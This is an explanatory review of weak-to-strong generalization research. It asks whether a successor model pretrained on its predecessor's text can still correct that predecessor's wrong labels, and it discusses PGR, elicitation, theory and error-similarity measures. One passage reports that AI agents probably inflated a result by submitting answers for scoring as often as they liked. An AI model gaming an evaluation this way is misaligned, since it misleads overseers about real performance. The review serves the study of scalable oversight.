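# Weak-to-Strong Generalization When the Successor Was Pretrained on Its Predecessor's Text

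## Weak-to-strong generalization and the knowledge it relies on

A capable language model trained on a less capable model's answers often becomes more accurate than those answers, an effect called weak-to-strong generalization. Researchers study it as a stand-in for a problem they expect later, when people will have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The usual explanation is that the capable model already had most of the relevant knowledge and mainly learned from the flawed answers which task to perform.

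That explanation depends on where the knowledge came from. Suppose a developer uses an existing model, the predecessor, to write most of the pretraining text for the next model, the successor. The developer then has the predecessor answer a set of practice questions and trains the successor on those answers, some of which are wrong. If the predecessor has the wrong boiling point for a compound, the error will probably appear in both the pretraining text and the practice answers. Can the successor still correct it?

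No developer has documented exactly this arrangement at full scale, but parts of it are already common. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model trained on 17 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) drawn from a 20-trillion-token mix. The data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for that mix, and about 6.5 trillion of those were web text that a model had rephrased. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a wholly synthetic corpus generated from about 50,000 Wikipedia articles. Anthropic's Transparency Hub lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among the training sources of Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026.

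### Pretraining, finetuning and latent knowledge

A language model learns in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict each next token in a very large body of text, called the corpus. Most of its knowledge of subjects such as chemistry, grammar and chess comes from this stage. In finetuning, developers train the model further for a particular task on a much smaller set of examples. Each example has a label, which is the answer the model should give.

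In weak-to-strong experiments, a more capable pretrained model, the strong student, learns from labels produced by a less capable model, the weak supervisor. The weak-to-strong gain is the student's accuracy after this training minus the supervisor's accuracy.

Latent knowledge is what a model has learned and could use on a task but does not show until a prompt or some finetuning brings it out. For example, a pretrained model asked whether a statement about photosynthesis is true may continue with another exam question, even if it has learned the answer, because many web pages list exam questions one after another. Some of the student's latent knowledge may have come from the supervisor, for instance through text the supervisor wrote. The rest is independent latent knowledge, and only that part can be relied on to be right where the supervisor is wrong.

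### The 2023 experiments

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the standard experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). Developers mostly steer models using human judgements of the models' output, which stops working once people can no longer tell good output from bad. Nobody had a superhuman model to test in 2023, so the team used a small model in place of the human judge.

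1. Finetune a small pretrained model on correct labels. This is the weak supervisor. On the language tasks the team trained it on half of each dataset, and its predictions on the other half became the weak labels.
2. Finetune a large pretrained model on the weak labels alone. This is the strong student.
3. Finetune the same large model on correct labels. Its accuracy serves as a ceiling, a rough measure of what the large model can do when bad labels are not holding it back.

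The team then computed the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct labels. In one of the team's side experiments, on image recognition, the supervisor was AlexNet, an old network that was right 56.6% of the time. A student that learned from AlexNet's labels reached 60.7%, and the same student with correct labels reached 63.7%. The gain is 4.1 points out of a possible 7.1, a PGR of about 58%. A second, stronger student reached 64.2% with AlexNet's labels and 74.9% with correct ones. Its gain was larger, at 7.6 points, but its PGR was only 41.5%, because the possible gain was 18.3 points. A larger gain can therefore come with a lower PGR, so it matters which measure a study reports.

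Burns and colleagues ran their main experiments on models from the GPT-4 family, with pretraining compute spanning seven orders of magnitude. A "GPT-2-level" supervisor is a small member of that family, not GPT-2. On 22 language classification tasks, covering areas such as commonsense reasoning, sentiment and ethics, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the gap. With the smallest supervisor, the median recovery was about 25%.

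Training with an "auxiliary confidence loss" then raised that 25% to nearly 80%. Ordinary finetuning penalises the student for departing from the weak label. This loss replaces part of the target with the student's own current answer, rounded to a firm yes or no. For the largest students, that part grows to three quarters of the target over the first fifth of training. The student can therefore keep its own answer when a label contradicts it, which helps only if its answer tends to be the better one.

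Results were weaker on other tasks. On chess puzzles, the PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors, though it could pass 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. Some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model without finetuning. Results were worst on reward modelling, where the model predicts which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human judgements alone would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

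Later work has raised the best results without making them dependable. On a chat-preference task, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, got a PGR of 0.23 from the best of four hand-tuned earlier methods and 0.97 from a method that AI agents found. The second figure is probably too high, because the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports that the student ended up worse than its supervisor on 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption.

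### Why a student can beat its labels

The student is trained to reproduce the weak labels, errors included, so it is not obvious that it should outperform its supervisor. With unlimited data, a student that fitted the labels perfectly would have a PGR of zero. Burns and colleagues explain the gain as elicitation of what the student already knows. In their example, a model that can write complicated code should already have a good idea of whether a piece of code does what the user asked. The supervisor then only has to show the student which question to answer, rather than teach it the skill, and labels that are right more often than not can be enough for that.

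Some of their measurements fit this account. On seven of the language tasks, the largest models did about as well when prompted with five correctly answered examples as they did after full finetuning on correct labels. Five examples cannot teach a model much science, so the models must already have had the knowledge, and it must have been easy to elicit. The team also fitted a linear classifier to a model's internal activations, using correct labels, and got 72% accuracy on average. Finetuning the model on *weak* labels first, some of which were wrong, made the right answers easier to recover from its activations. A linear classifier fitted after that finetuning, again using correct labels, reached 78%, compared with 82% for full finetuning on correct labels.

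*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) provides more direct evidence and also reports how well each student did before it saw any labels. Its main result is that filtering out unreliable weak labels brings students close to what correct labels achieve, but its unfiltered baseline is more useful here. The supervisor was Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model that averaged 52.6% across five multiple-choice tests of science and everyday knowledge.

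| Student | Before any labels | After unfiltered weak labels | After correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 52.6 | 59.2 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 69.1 | 74.0 | 74.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.0 | 78.5 | 80.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.3 | 83.8 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.0 |

The 8B student finished 31.2 points above its supervisor, but 24.7 of those points were in place before training began. The labels added between 4.9 and 6.6 points for students of every size in the table, and between 0.9 and 5.9 points in a second model family, OLMo2. So in these tests, nearly all of the difference between small and large weak-to-strong gains comes from the students' accuracy before training. Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure "recovery" from the student's own starting accuracy, which excludes that advantage, so their percentages are not comparable with PGR. For the 8B student trained on unfiltered labels,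 recovery is 82%, while PGR is about 96%.

In the first row of the table, the student and the supervisor are the same model, yet it gained 6.6 points from training on its own answers. This gain is hard to explain purely as the elicitation of superior knowledge. Presumably the training taught the model the format of the tests and made its answers more consistent. Whatever the cause, a student can improve somewhat without knowing anything its supervisor doesn't.

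Theorists have proposed other mechanisms. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) sorts earlier theories into three groups. They hold that the student outperforms its teacher because it can represent more, because it is trained with stronger or different regularization (constraints that discourage too close a fit), or because training stops before it learns the teacher's errors. None of these explanations requires the student to have been pretrained on text. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) present evidence against them in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They tested hundreds of intermediate checkpoints of real language models and found that the gain appeared only after enough pretraining. Elicitation seems to be the main explanation for language models, though probably not a complete one.

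A failed transfer by Wen and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They took one of their agents' best ideas, which uses the student's own preferences to correct the weak labels, and applied it to Claude Sonnet 4.0 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. They attributed this to the pretrained model's preferences between the replies being too faint to correct the labels. They suspect that their method of eliciting those preferences was crude, so the model may have had the knowledge in a form that was hard to reach.

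### Pretraining leakage and the shared corpus

Burns and colleagues were open about a way in which their students had it easy. They call it pretraining leakage. The GPT-4 family had read an enormous amount of text by competent people, and that text very likely contained science questions much like the ones in the tests, with good answers nearby. The chess students had read records of games, but only games between players rated 1800 or higher, which is well above a casual player. A student with that background has already seen the task done at a level above its supervisor's. The labels need only remind it. A future superhuman model would have no superhuman text to read, and its best knowledge might be harder to bring out. (The team also worried that such a model might find it easier than theirs did to imitate its supervisor's mistakes.)

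The image experiment was an attempt to test weak-to-strong generalization without leakage. The students were built on vision models that had learned from pictures alone, without classification labels, and they still beat AlexNet, their supervisor. This is decent evidence that a student need not have seen the task performed. But the students had still learned from photographs, which AlexNet did not produce, so the experiment does not test what happens when a student is pretrained on its supervisor's output.

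The language experiments have the same feature, though it is less visible. All the GPT-4-family models were pretrained on the same dataset, but this does not mean that the student's knowledge depended on the supervisor's. If the small supervisor learned a chemistry textbook's content incorrectly or failed to retain it, the large student could still learn the chemistry, because it trained on the textbook itself and not on the supervisor's account of it. Sharing a source probably makes two models err alike more often, but it does not add one model's errors to the other's training data.

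A successor pretrained on its predecessor's text learns what textbooks contain only from the predecessor's version, including its gaps and mistakes, and that text is written at roughly the predecessor's level. This reverses the effect of pretraining leakage in the 2023 experiments, where the students had already seen the task done better than their supervisor could do it. The successor has mostly seen the task done the way its supervisor does it.

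### The argument

Put as premises and a conclusion, the worry is this:

1. A student beats its supervisor's labels by drawing on knowledge that did not come from the supervisor.
2. A pretraining corpus that the supervisor wrote removes that knowledge.
3. So the weak-to-strong gain shrinks as the supervisor's share of the corpus grows.

The first premise is at best mostly true, since Qwen3-0.6B improved on its own labels. But it gained only 6.6 points, while the 8B student gained 31.2, and a successor could lose that 24.6-point difference.

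The second premise is more open to challenge. It is most plausible when the predecessor writes from memory, because the text then contains only information the predecessor already had. But much synthetic text is not written from memory. The rephrased web pages in Trinity Large's training mix, for example, come from grounded generation, in which the model writes from a source document that supplies the facts. A predecessor that is wrong about a substance's boiling point may still copy it correctly from a handbook. Its successor would then have read the right figure, and would have some basis for disagreeing when the predecessor later labels a question about it from memory.

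## How much of the gain depends on pretraining

The argument's first premise is that a student needs knowledge it had before it saw any labels, and that this knowledge must have come from somewhere other than the supervisor. Nearly all the evidence so far concerns whether the student needs prior knowledge. This evidence consists of one large study of partly trained language models and several mathematical models. In some of the mathematical models, a student beats its supervisor without any pretraining.

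### Pretraining as a head start

Yao and colleagues accompany their checkpoint study with a mathematical model of why pretraining should matter. An input in this model is a list of d numbers, written x, and learning a task means finding one direction in the space of possible inputs. Four directions matter:

- v* is the true direction. The correct answer for x is f(v*·x), where the dot product v*·x measures how far x extends along v*, and f is a fixed curve that turns this measurement into an answer.
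- v_weak is the supervisor's direction, so the weak labels are f(v_weak·x). It points partly the right way, and the resulting errors are systematic, not random slips.
- v is the direction along which the inputs themselves vary most.
- w is the student's direction, which training adjusts.

Each direction has length 1, so the dot product of two of them is their correlation. It is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular.

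In pretraining, the student sees inputs without labels and estimates v by principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation. It then starts finetuning from that estimate. Whether this helps depends on how well v lines up with v*, a quantity Yao and colleagues call ρ. Loosely, a language model learns from raw text which distinctions tend to matter, so it has a head start on a later task that depends on one of them.

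The main theorem concerns a region around v* in which training on the weak labels still moves the student toward the truth. The student is inside it if its correlation with v* is at least some threshold τ. To start there, the student needs inputs that vary enough along v for the direction to be detectable, and ρ has to exceed τ by a margin. The proof also requires small training steps and a supervisor whose bias is not too large. The student's expected squared distance from v* after T steps is then at most

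r^T × (2 − 2τ) + (1 − r^T) × (7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ²)

plus a term that vanishes as d grows. Here r is slightly less than 1, so r^T shrinks as training goes on. At the start the bound is 2 − 2τ, the squared distance at the edge of the region. As r^T shrinks, the bound approaches the expression in the last bracket, where δ is the step size, G the noise in individual steps, μ the strength of the pull toward the truth and φ the supervisor's bias. Smaller steps reduce 7δG/μ, but 2φ²/μ² remains however long the training runs. The bound therefore falls quickly at first and then levels off at a floor that depends on the supervisor's bias.

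A student that starts from a random direction fails to learn the task because its initial correlation with v* is only about 1/√d, or 0.01 when d is 10,000, which is too small for training to amplify. However, this student also fails when trained on correct labels. Yao and colleagues assume that the task has no simple trend for training to follow and that the number of examples is only proportional to d. Under those assumptions, a student needs pretraining to learn the task at all, so the result is not specific to weak supervision.

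The guarantee also covers only students that start out nearly right. For three example curves, the region provably extends 0.6 to 6.1 degrees from v*, depending on the curve, whereas the supervisor in most of the simulations is 60 degrees from v* (a correlation of 0.5). Simulations suggest a much wider region of about 50 degrees, but at that distance the supervisor's bias was larger than the pull toward the truth in all three settings tested.

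In one simulation, students started at correlations of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 with the true direction. The student at 0.1 never beat the supervisor, while those at 0.7 and 0.9 did. But those two were closer to the true direction than the supervisor before training on any labels, much like the larger Qwen3 students in Uzunoğlu and colleagues' experiment. Another simulation is more informative, because a student that started at 0.4, behind the supervisor, still overtook it at a suitable learning rate. This is probably because their errors differed. If their errors are unrelated, the direction halfway between them has a correlation of about 0.58 with the true direction, higher than either. The advantage fades if training continues too long, because v_weak reproduces the weak labels exactly and the student drifts toward it.

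### Checkpoints of real language models

Pythia and OLMo are families of open language models whose developers published checkpoints, which are copies saved at many points during pretraining. Yao and colleagues trained each of 154 Pythia-6.9B checkpoints and 317 OLMo-7B checkpoints as a strong student. The supervisors were models of about a billion parameters, such as Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B.

The task was reward modelling (predicting which of two replies is better), on which Burns and colleagues had their weakest results. The team used one dataset about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. For each, they set aside 4,000 examples for training on correct labels, 4,000 for the supervisor to label and 4,000 for testing, and averaged the student's results over five random seeds.

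In both families and on both datasets, students built on early checkpoints did no better than the supervisor. With more pretraining, accuracy rose past the supervisor's level, then stopped improving and fluctuated. For Pythia, the early checkpoints that brought no gain are about the first 15, which are closely spaced and cover only the first few percent of pretraining.

This is good evidence that the student needs some pretraining, but it is easy to overinterpret. The supervisor stayed the same throughout, while the student went from a nearly random network to a finished model. An early checkpoint has more parameters than its supervisor but is not yet more capable, so it would be surprising if it outperformed it. The main results compare the student's accuracy only with the supervisor's. A more demanding test would also compare each checkpoint's accuracy with what it achieves when trained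 on correct labels, to show whether pretraining makes students better at overcoming bad labels or just more capable overall.

Yao and colleagues also investigated which aspect of pretraining matters. They trained a linear classifier, or probe, on the last-layer activations of each checkpoint, using correct labels. If the probe is accurate, the model already represents the difference between good and bad replies in a form that is easy to extract. They then compared how well probe accuracy and ordinary evaluation loss (how badly the model predicts text) tracked the student's accuracy after weak supervision. The figures below are R², the share of the variation in the student's accuracy that each measure accounts for.

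| Model and dataset | Probe accuracy | Evaluation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, harmlessness | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Pythia, helpfulness | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| OLMo, harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| OLMo, helpfulness | 0.44 | 0.45 |

In three of the four cases, whether the model had learned this particular distinction mattered more than how well it predicted text in general, which fits the elicitation account. The comparison somewhat favors the probe, though, because the students were also linear classifiers on top of frozen models, so student and probe differed mainly in whose labels they learned from. With full finetuning, the correlation might well be lower.

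### What the student brings and what the labels add

Theories differ on what the student gets from pretraining and what it must get from the supervisor's labels. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) uses the example of holding a conversation in an unfamiliar language, which takes logical reasoning as well as vocabulary and grammar. Reasoning is hard to learn but useful almost everywhere, while vocabulary and grammar are easy to learn but specific to the language. A small supervisor can learn the vocabulary and grammar, and a student that can already reason from broad pretraining needs only those.

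In Moniri and Hassani's mathematical version, the correct answer is the sum of an easy part and a hard part, each depending on its own direction. The supervisor starts from random weights and takes one training step on correct answers. It partly learns the easy direction and learns nothing about the hard one. The student starts with some alignment to the hard direction, takes one step on the supervisor's labels, and ends up partly aligned with both. The proof covers only that one step, and they warn that too much training on the supervisor's labels can make the student forget the hard skill. The student's hard skill cannot have come from this supervisor, which never had it, so they assume the student's knowledge is independent rather than testing whether it is.

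*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) also studies reward modelling, but its student starts with less. The true reward is a sum of many components, one for each task, and each component depends on a single direction. Pretraining gives the student the small subspace that contains each direction, but not the direction itself. The supervisor specialises in one task, and its labels let the student find the direction for that task within the subspace. Awano and Suzuki call this feature elicitation. Because the student searches only the subspace, the number of examples it needs grows as s^(3/2), where s is the dimension of the subspace, and does not depend on the much larger input dimension d.

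This proves that weak labels can bring out latent knowledge efficiently, but not that the student overtakes its supervisor on the task being taught. Awano and Suzuki note that the student's error in finding the direction has a floor, which includes the supervisor's own error. The student's advantage is that it keeps its other skills while it learns this one, provided that those skills occupy enough of the network. Their account also relies little on the supervisor and student being independent. The supervisor they show how to train starts from the same subspace as the student, so knowledge that both models share is enough for this kind of elicitation.

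Somerstep and colleagues state the requirement most directly in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (2025). Their proof, as Yao and colleagues summarise it, treats a pretrained model as a mixture of components and assumes that some weighted average of those components gives the right answers. For example, a model that has read both careful and careless chemists can answer like either. If the weak labels are mostly right, they fit the careful chemist better, so the student can answer as the careful chemist would, even where a label is wrong. A student without suitable components can't do this, and ordinary finetuning teaches it the supervisor's systematic errors.

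### Gains without pretraining

Moniri and Hassani also analyse a case in which the student has no prior knowledge. Supervisor and student both use ridge regression, each with its own penalty. This method fits a linear relationship while penalising large coefficients, so that the fit is less affected by random fluctuations in the data. The supervisor learns from correct answers with random noise added, and the student learns from the supervisor's answers to new inputs.

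The best penalty for the supervisor is the variance of the noise multiplied by the ratio of input dimensions to training examples. With a noise variance of 1, 500 dimensions and 2,000 examples, it is 0.25. The student can outperform the supervisor only if the supervisor's penalty is smaller than this. In that case the supervisor has fitted some of the noise, and a student with a suitable penalty can remove part of it. A student with fewer examples than dimensions must meet a further condition, and may not be able to outperform the supervisor at all. The gain therefore comes entirely from correcting the supervisor's poor tuning.

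They then add pretraining to the same setting by giving the student an estimate of the true direction, with correlation ζ. This lowers the student's error by an amount proportional to ζ², so a correlation of 0.3 provides only 9% of the benefit of a perfect estimate. If ζ is high enough, the student can now beat even a supervisor with the best possible penalty. This is perhaps the cleanest theoretical comparison available, since only the student's prior knowledge changes.

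Ridge regression is a very simple setting, however, and in other settings a student with no pretraining can beat a well-trained supervisor. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* for two-layer networks whose bottom layer is random and fixed, so that only the top layer learns. The student's only advantage is its size, since it has many units and the supervisor has few.

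The gain depends on the order in which the student learns. A wide network of this kind learns broad patterns early in training and fine detail later. If the correct answers consist mostly of broad patterns, while the small supervisor's errors look more like irregular detail, the student learns the correct part of the labels before it learns the errors. The gain lasts only if training stops at that point, because further training makes the student copy the errors too.

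The gain can be large, but it has a limit. If the loss (mean squared error) is scaled so that a model that always answers zero has a loss of 1, the student's loss can fall to about the square of the supervisor's loss, but never below three quarters of that square.

| Supervisor's loss | Its square | Lowest possible student loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0075 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.000075 |

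A good supervisor can therefore have a student whose loss is a hundredth of its own, while a poor one with a loss of 0.5 cannot have a student with a loss much below 0.19. This is discouraging because the original purpose of the research is to get good results from poor supervisors. Passing the labels through a chain of students, each teaching the next, helps only somewhat, since the final loss still cannot fall below a quarter of the square of the first supervisor's loss. Medvedev and colleagues also point out that the limit does not apply to a student whose top layer was pretrained, because that student may start out close to the right answer.

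Later work suggests that the limit is close to what such students achieve. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) derives the squared relationship for networks with ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron, though it has to assume that the random features behave like Gaussian ones. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Features Ridge Regression* reports a gain large enough to change the scaling law for test error.

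*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh et al., 2025) studies networks somewhat closer to those used in practice. The supervisor is a linear convolutional network, and the student is a nonlinear one whose features change during training. With plenty of data, the student corrects wrong labels early in training, but overtraining can undo the improvement. With little data, the student fits the noise in its examples, and whether this does any harm depends on the amount of data.

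Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, obtain the largest gain. Their models sort inputs into two classes. The supervisor learns from a set of correctly labeled inputs and then labels a far larger set for the student, which fits all of these labels exactly, including the wrong ones. As the amount of data grows, the supervisor's accuracy approaches 50%, while the student's approaches 100%.

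Fitting wrong labels exactly would normally ruin a model, but it does little harm here because the student has far more features than examples. The effect of the wrong labels spreads over a huge number of unimportant features, where it barely changes predictions on new inputs, a phenomenon called "benign overfitting". The supervisor has learned a small trace of the truth, and the student's features give that trace more weight than the supervisor's do. The trace dominates if there are enough labels; otherwise the student guesses at random like its supervisor. In some versions of the setup, the same student also fails when it trains on the supervisor's n correct labels, so a large number of bad labels can be more useful than a small number of good ones.

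This need not contradict the limit in random-feature networks, where a student's loss could not fall much below 0.75 if its supervisor was nearly useless, with a loss close to 1. Medvedev and colleagues measure squared error, while Wu and Sahai count only wrong classifications. A student whose outputs have the right sign but are far too small can classify every input correctly and still have a high squared error.

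Wu and Sahai's result is also only a partial counterexample to the need for pretraining. Their Gaussian features are an idealised version of what a model learns in pretraining, and the true direction is among the few that the student's features emphasise. Although the student isn't given the answers in advance, it starts with a representation that makes them easy to find. Wu and Sahai present this as a case where ordinary finetuning on weak labels succeeds, whereas they read Somerstep and colleagues as saying that it tends to fail.

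The mathematical models therefore rule out the strongest form of the premise, that a student can never beat its supervisor without prior knowledge. They do not show how much the alternatives to prior knowledge contribute in language models, though the 6.6 points that Qwen3-0.6B gained from its own labels give a rough idea.

### Amount of pretraining and source of the text

None of these studies pretrains the student on text the supervisor wrote. In Yao and colleagues' model, v is a property of the inputs, which the supervisor does not influence. Wu and Sahai mention that training on synthetic data resembles their setup, but assume the inputs come from the true distribution and leave synthetic inputs to future work.

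Yao and colleagues' equations also cover an extreme case that they do not discuss. Suppose the supervisor had shaped the pretraining data so thoroughly that v was the same as v_weak, and the student learned v perfectly. The student's answer to every input would already match the weak label, so the training error would be zero and finetuning would change nothing. The weak-to-strong gain would therefore be zero despite plenty of pretraining.

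That is a reason to suspect that independence matters, but it comes from a limiting case of a simplified model. In the experiment on real language models, each later checkpoint had read more of the same corpus, and no version replaced that corpus with text written by the supervisor. The experiment therefore supports the need for pretraining, but not yet the need for independence.

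## What makes a student's knowledge independent of its supervisor's

A student's knowledge can be independent of its supervisor's in at least three senses. It is independent by origin if it did not reach the student through the supervisor, which is the sense used in defining independent latent knowledge. Checking this would require tracing the student's training data. Two models are independent by error if they fail on different questions, or at least fail together no more often than chance would produce given their accuracies. Anyone with both models' answers can measure this without knowing how either was trained. Finally, two models are independent by representation if they rely on different features of the input. For example, one spam filter might use the wording of a message and another the sender's address.

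A student's knowledge can be independent of its supervisor's in its origin or in its errors, and neither kind of independence guarantees the other. The worry about a successor pretrained on its predecessor's text concerns origin, but a student outperforms its supervisor by being right where the supervisor is wrong, which depends on their errors being different.

Two models pretrained on the same human-written corpus, as in the 2023 experiments, are independent by origin because neither influenced the other, but they can still make the same errors. If thousands of pages in the corpus repeat a popular misconception about lightning and only a few correct it, both models will probably learn the misconception. Both may also miss a fact that appears on a single page. The student cannot correct its supervisor on questions where they share an error.

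A student that guesses at random makes errors unrelated to anyone else's, but its guesses carry no information about the right answers. Independent errors are useful only if the student is also fairly accurate.

### Measuring shared errors

Accurate models agree often even if nothing connects them. If each of two models is right on a random 90% of yes/no questions, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure they call Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA:

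CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The observed agreement is the chance that both models give the same answer, averaged over all questions, if each draws its answer at random from the probabilities it assigns to the options. The expected agreement is what two unrelated models with the same accuracies would reach. If the models give firm yes/no answers with accuracies a and b, it is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). When questions have more than two options, the second term is smaller, because two unrelated models that are both wrong will often choose different wrong answers. A CAPA of 0 means that the models agree no more than their accuracies imply, and a negative value means that they agree less. For firm yes/no answers, CAPA is the same as error consistency, an older measure.

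Suppose a supervisor answers 700 of 1,000 yes/no questions correctly. The table compares it with three possible students, all of which give firm answers.

| | Errors independent of the supervisor's | All errors among the supervisor's | Full copy of the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's correct answers | 800 | 800 | 700 |
| Supervisor wrong, student right | 240 | 100 | 0 |
| Supervisor right, student wrong | 140 | 0 | 0 |
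| Both wrong | 60 | 200 | 300 |
| At least one right | 940 | 800 | 700 |
| CAPA | 0 | 0.74 | 1 |

If the models' errors are independent, their expected agreement is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. They agree on 620 questions, so CAPA is 0. If the student is instead wrong only on questions the supervisor also gets wrong, they agree on 900, and CAPA is (0.90 − 0.62) / 0.38, or about 0.74.

The two students with 800 correct answers differ in which questions they get wrong. The one whose errors are independent of the supervisor's could correct 240 of the supervisor's 300 mistakes, and the supervisor could correct it on another 140 questions, so a perfect combination of the two models would get 940 right. The student whose errors all lie among the supervisor's could correct only 100 mistakes, and the supervisor has no correct answers that this student lacks.

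CAPA can understate the similarity between uncertain models. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 70% on every question scores 0 against an exact copy of itself, not 1, because answers drawn at random from the two models' probabilities agree no more often than those of unrelated models would. A low CAPA between uncertain models is therefore weak evidence that their knowledge differs.

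Shared difficulty has the opposite effect. Suppose 500 of the questions are easy and each of two models fails 10% of them, while the other 500 are hard and each model fails 50%. Within each half, the models' failures are independent. Both models are 70% accurate overall, so they would be expected to share 90 errors if their failures were independent across all the questions, but they share 130 (5 on easy questions and 125 on hard ones). Their CAPA is about 0.19, even though their errors are correlated only because the same questions are hard for both.

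In *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) try to remove this effect. They estimate each question's difficulty from the share of other models that fail it, then calculate how often two models would both fail at that difficulty if nothing else linked them. They give more weight to joint failures on easy questions, which are less likely to happen by chance. They still found statistically significant dependence among 18 models from six families.

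It is right to adjust the overlap in errors for question difficulty when looking for signs that one model influenced another. But the unadjusted overlap matters more for predicting a weak-to-strong gain, because a student that fails the hard questions, for whatever reason, cannot correct its supervisor on them.

### How alike separately built models are

Models from different developers roughly fit the case of two models with a shared human corpus, since developers train on much the same public web text. Goel and colleagues computed CAPA for 130 models on two multiple-choice benchmarks. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend was steeper among models finetuned to follow instructions, perhaps because developers use similar instruction data. Similarity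 was only slightly higher on the hardest questions, so Goel and colleagues doubt that difficulty explains the trend.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that two models often agree even when both are wrong, and that pairs of accurate models agree more often.

The studies from 2026 mostly confirm that separately built models share errors, though they differ in how well they rule out explanations other than dependence between the models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and reports an average error correlation of 0.77, against the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when an unlikely event happens. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question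 chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, which would also raise this figure.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, account for tempting wrong answers by checking how often other models agree on them. They compared 38 models on ten benchmarks and measured how differently the models write by compressing pairs of answers to open-ended prompts together, because texts that share more patterns compress to a smaller file. Excess agreement on wrong answers averaged 0.167 among the pairs of models that wrote most alike and 0.086 among those that wrote least alike, where 0 is chance. The association between difference in writing and excess agreement was modest (a rank correlation of −0.216 after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning) but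 negative on all ten benchmarks.

Even models that look very different share more errors than chance would produce, but it is less clear how many of these pairs were developed independently. Kuai and colleagues point out that developers often train models on other models' output, and outsiders cannot always tell. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, with no publicly stated link between them. Some of the convergence among accurate models may therefore come from one model learning from another rather than from the human text they share.

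Shared errors can also be a minority of all errors. In the Colombian law benchmark, at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Some of those right answers must have been lucky guesses. A majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best model, so voting did not bring out the extra knowledge. A student learning from weak labels has a similar problem because it must somehow tell its own good answers from its supervisor's.

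### Similarity and the size of the gain

Goel and colleagues also tested whether a student gains more from a supervisor whose errors differ from its own. They paired each of four supervisors of one to three billion parameters with each of three students of seven to nine billion, and ran all 12 pairs on 15 of the language tasks from the 2023 experiments. They followed Burns and colleagues' procedure, including the confidence loss, and measured CAPA between each student and its supervisor before training the student on weak labels.

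| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before weak labels | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student after weak labels | 82.5% |
| Student after correct labels | 86.3% |
| Supervisor or correctly trained student right | 89.2% |

Goel and colleagues measure a gain of 7.4 points from the student's starting accuracy. The gain over the supervisor's accuracy is 3.3 points, and the PGR calculated from these averages is about 46%. Unlike the larger Qwen3 students in Uzunoğlu and colleagues' experiment, these students started out less accurate than their supervisors.

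The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, so students improved most on tasks where their errors overlapped least with the supervisor's. The correlation weakened to −0.35 after the team controlled for the accuracy gap between supervisor and student. Similarity alone therefore accounts for about 72% of the variation in gain (0.85 squared), but only about 12% of the variation that the accuracy gap leaves unexplained (0.35 squared). The second figure is more relevant, because a student that is much less accurate than its supervisor has a lot to learn from it regardless of how their errors overlap.

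Similarity and gain might also be correlated for a less interesting reason. A student that has not yet learned what a task requires will answer almost at random, so its errors will look independent of the supervisor's. It will then improve a lot once it learns the task from the labels, even if it knew nothing the supervisor didn't. Controlling for the accuracy gap probably removes some of this effect, but perhaps not all.

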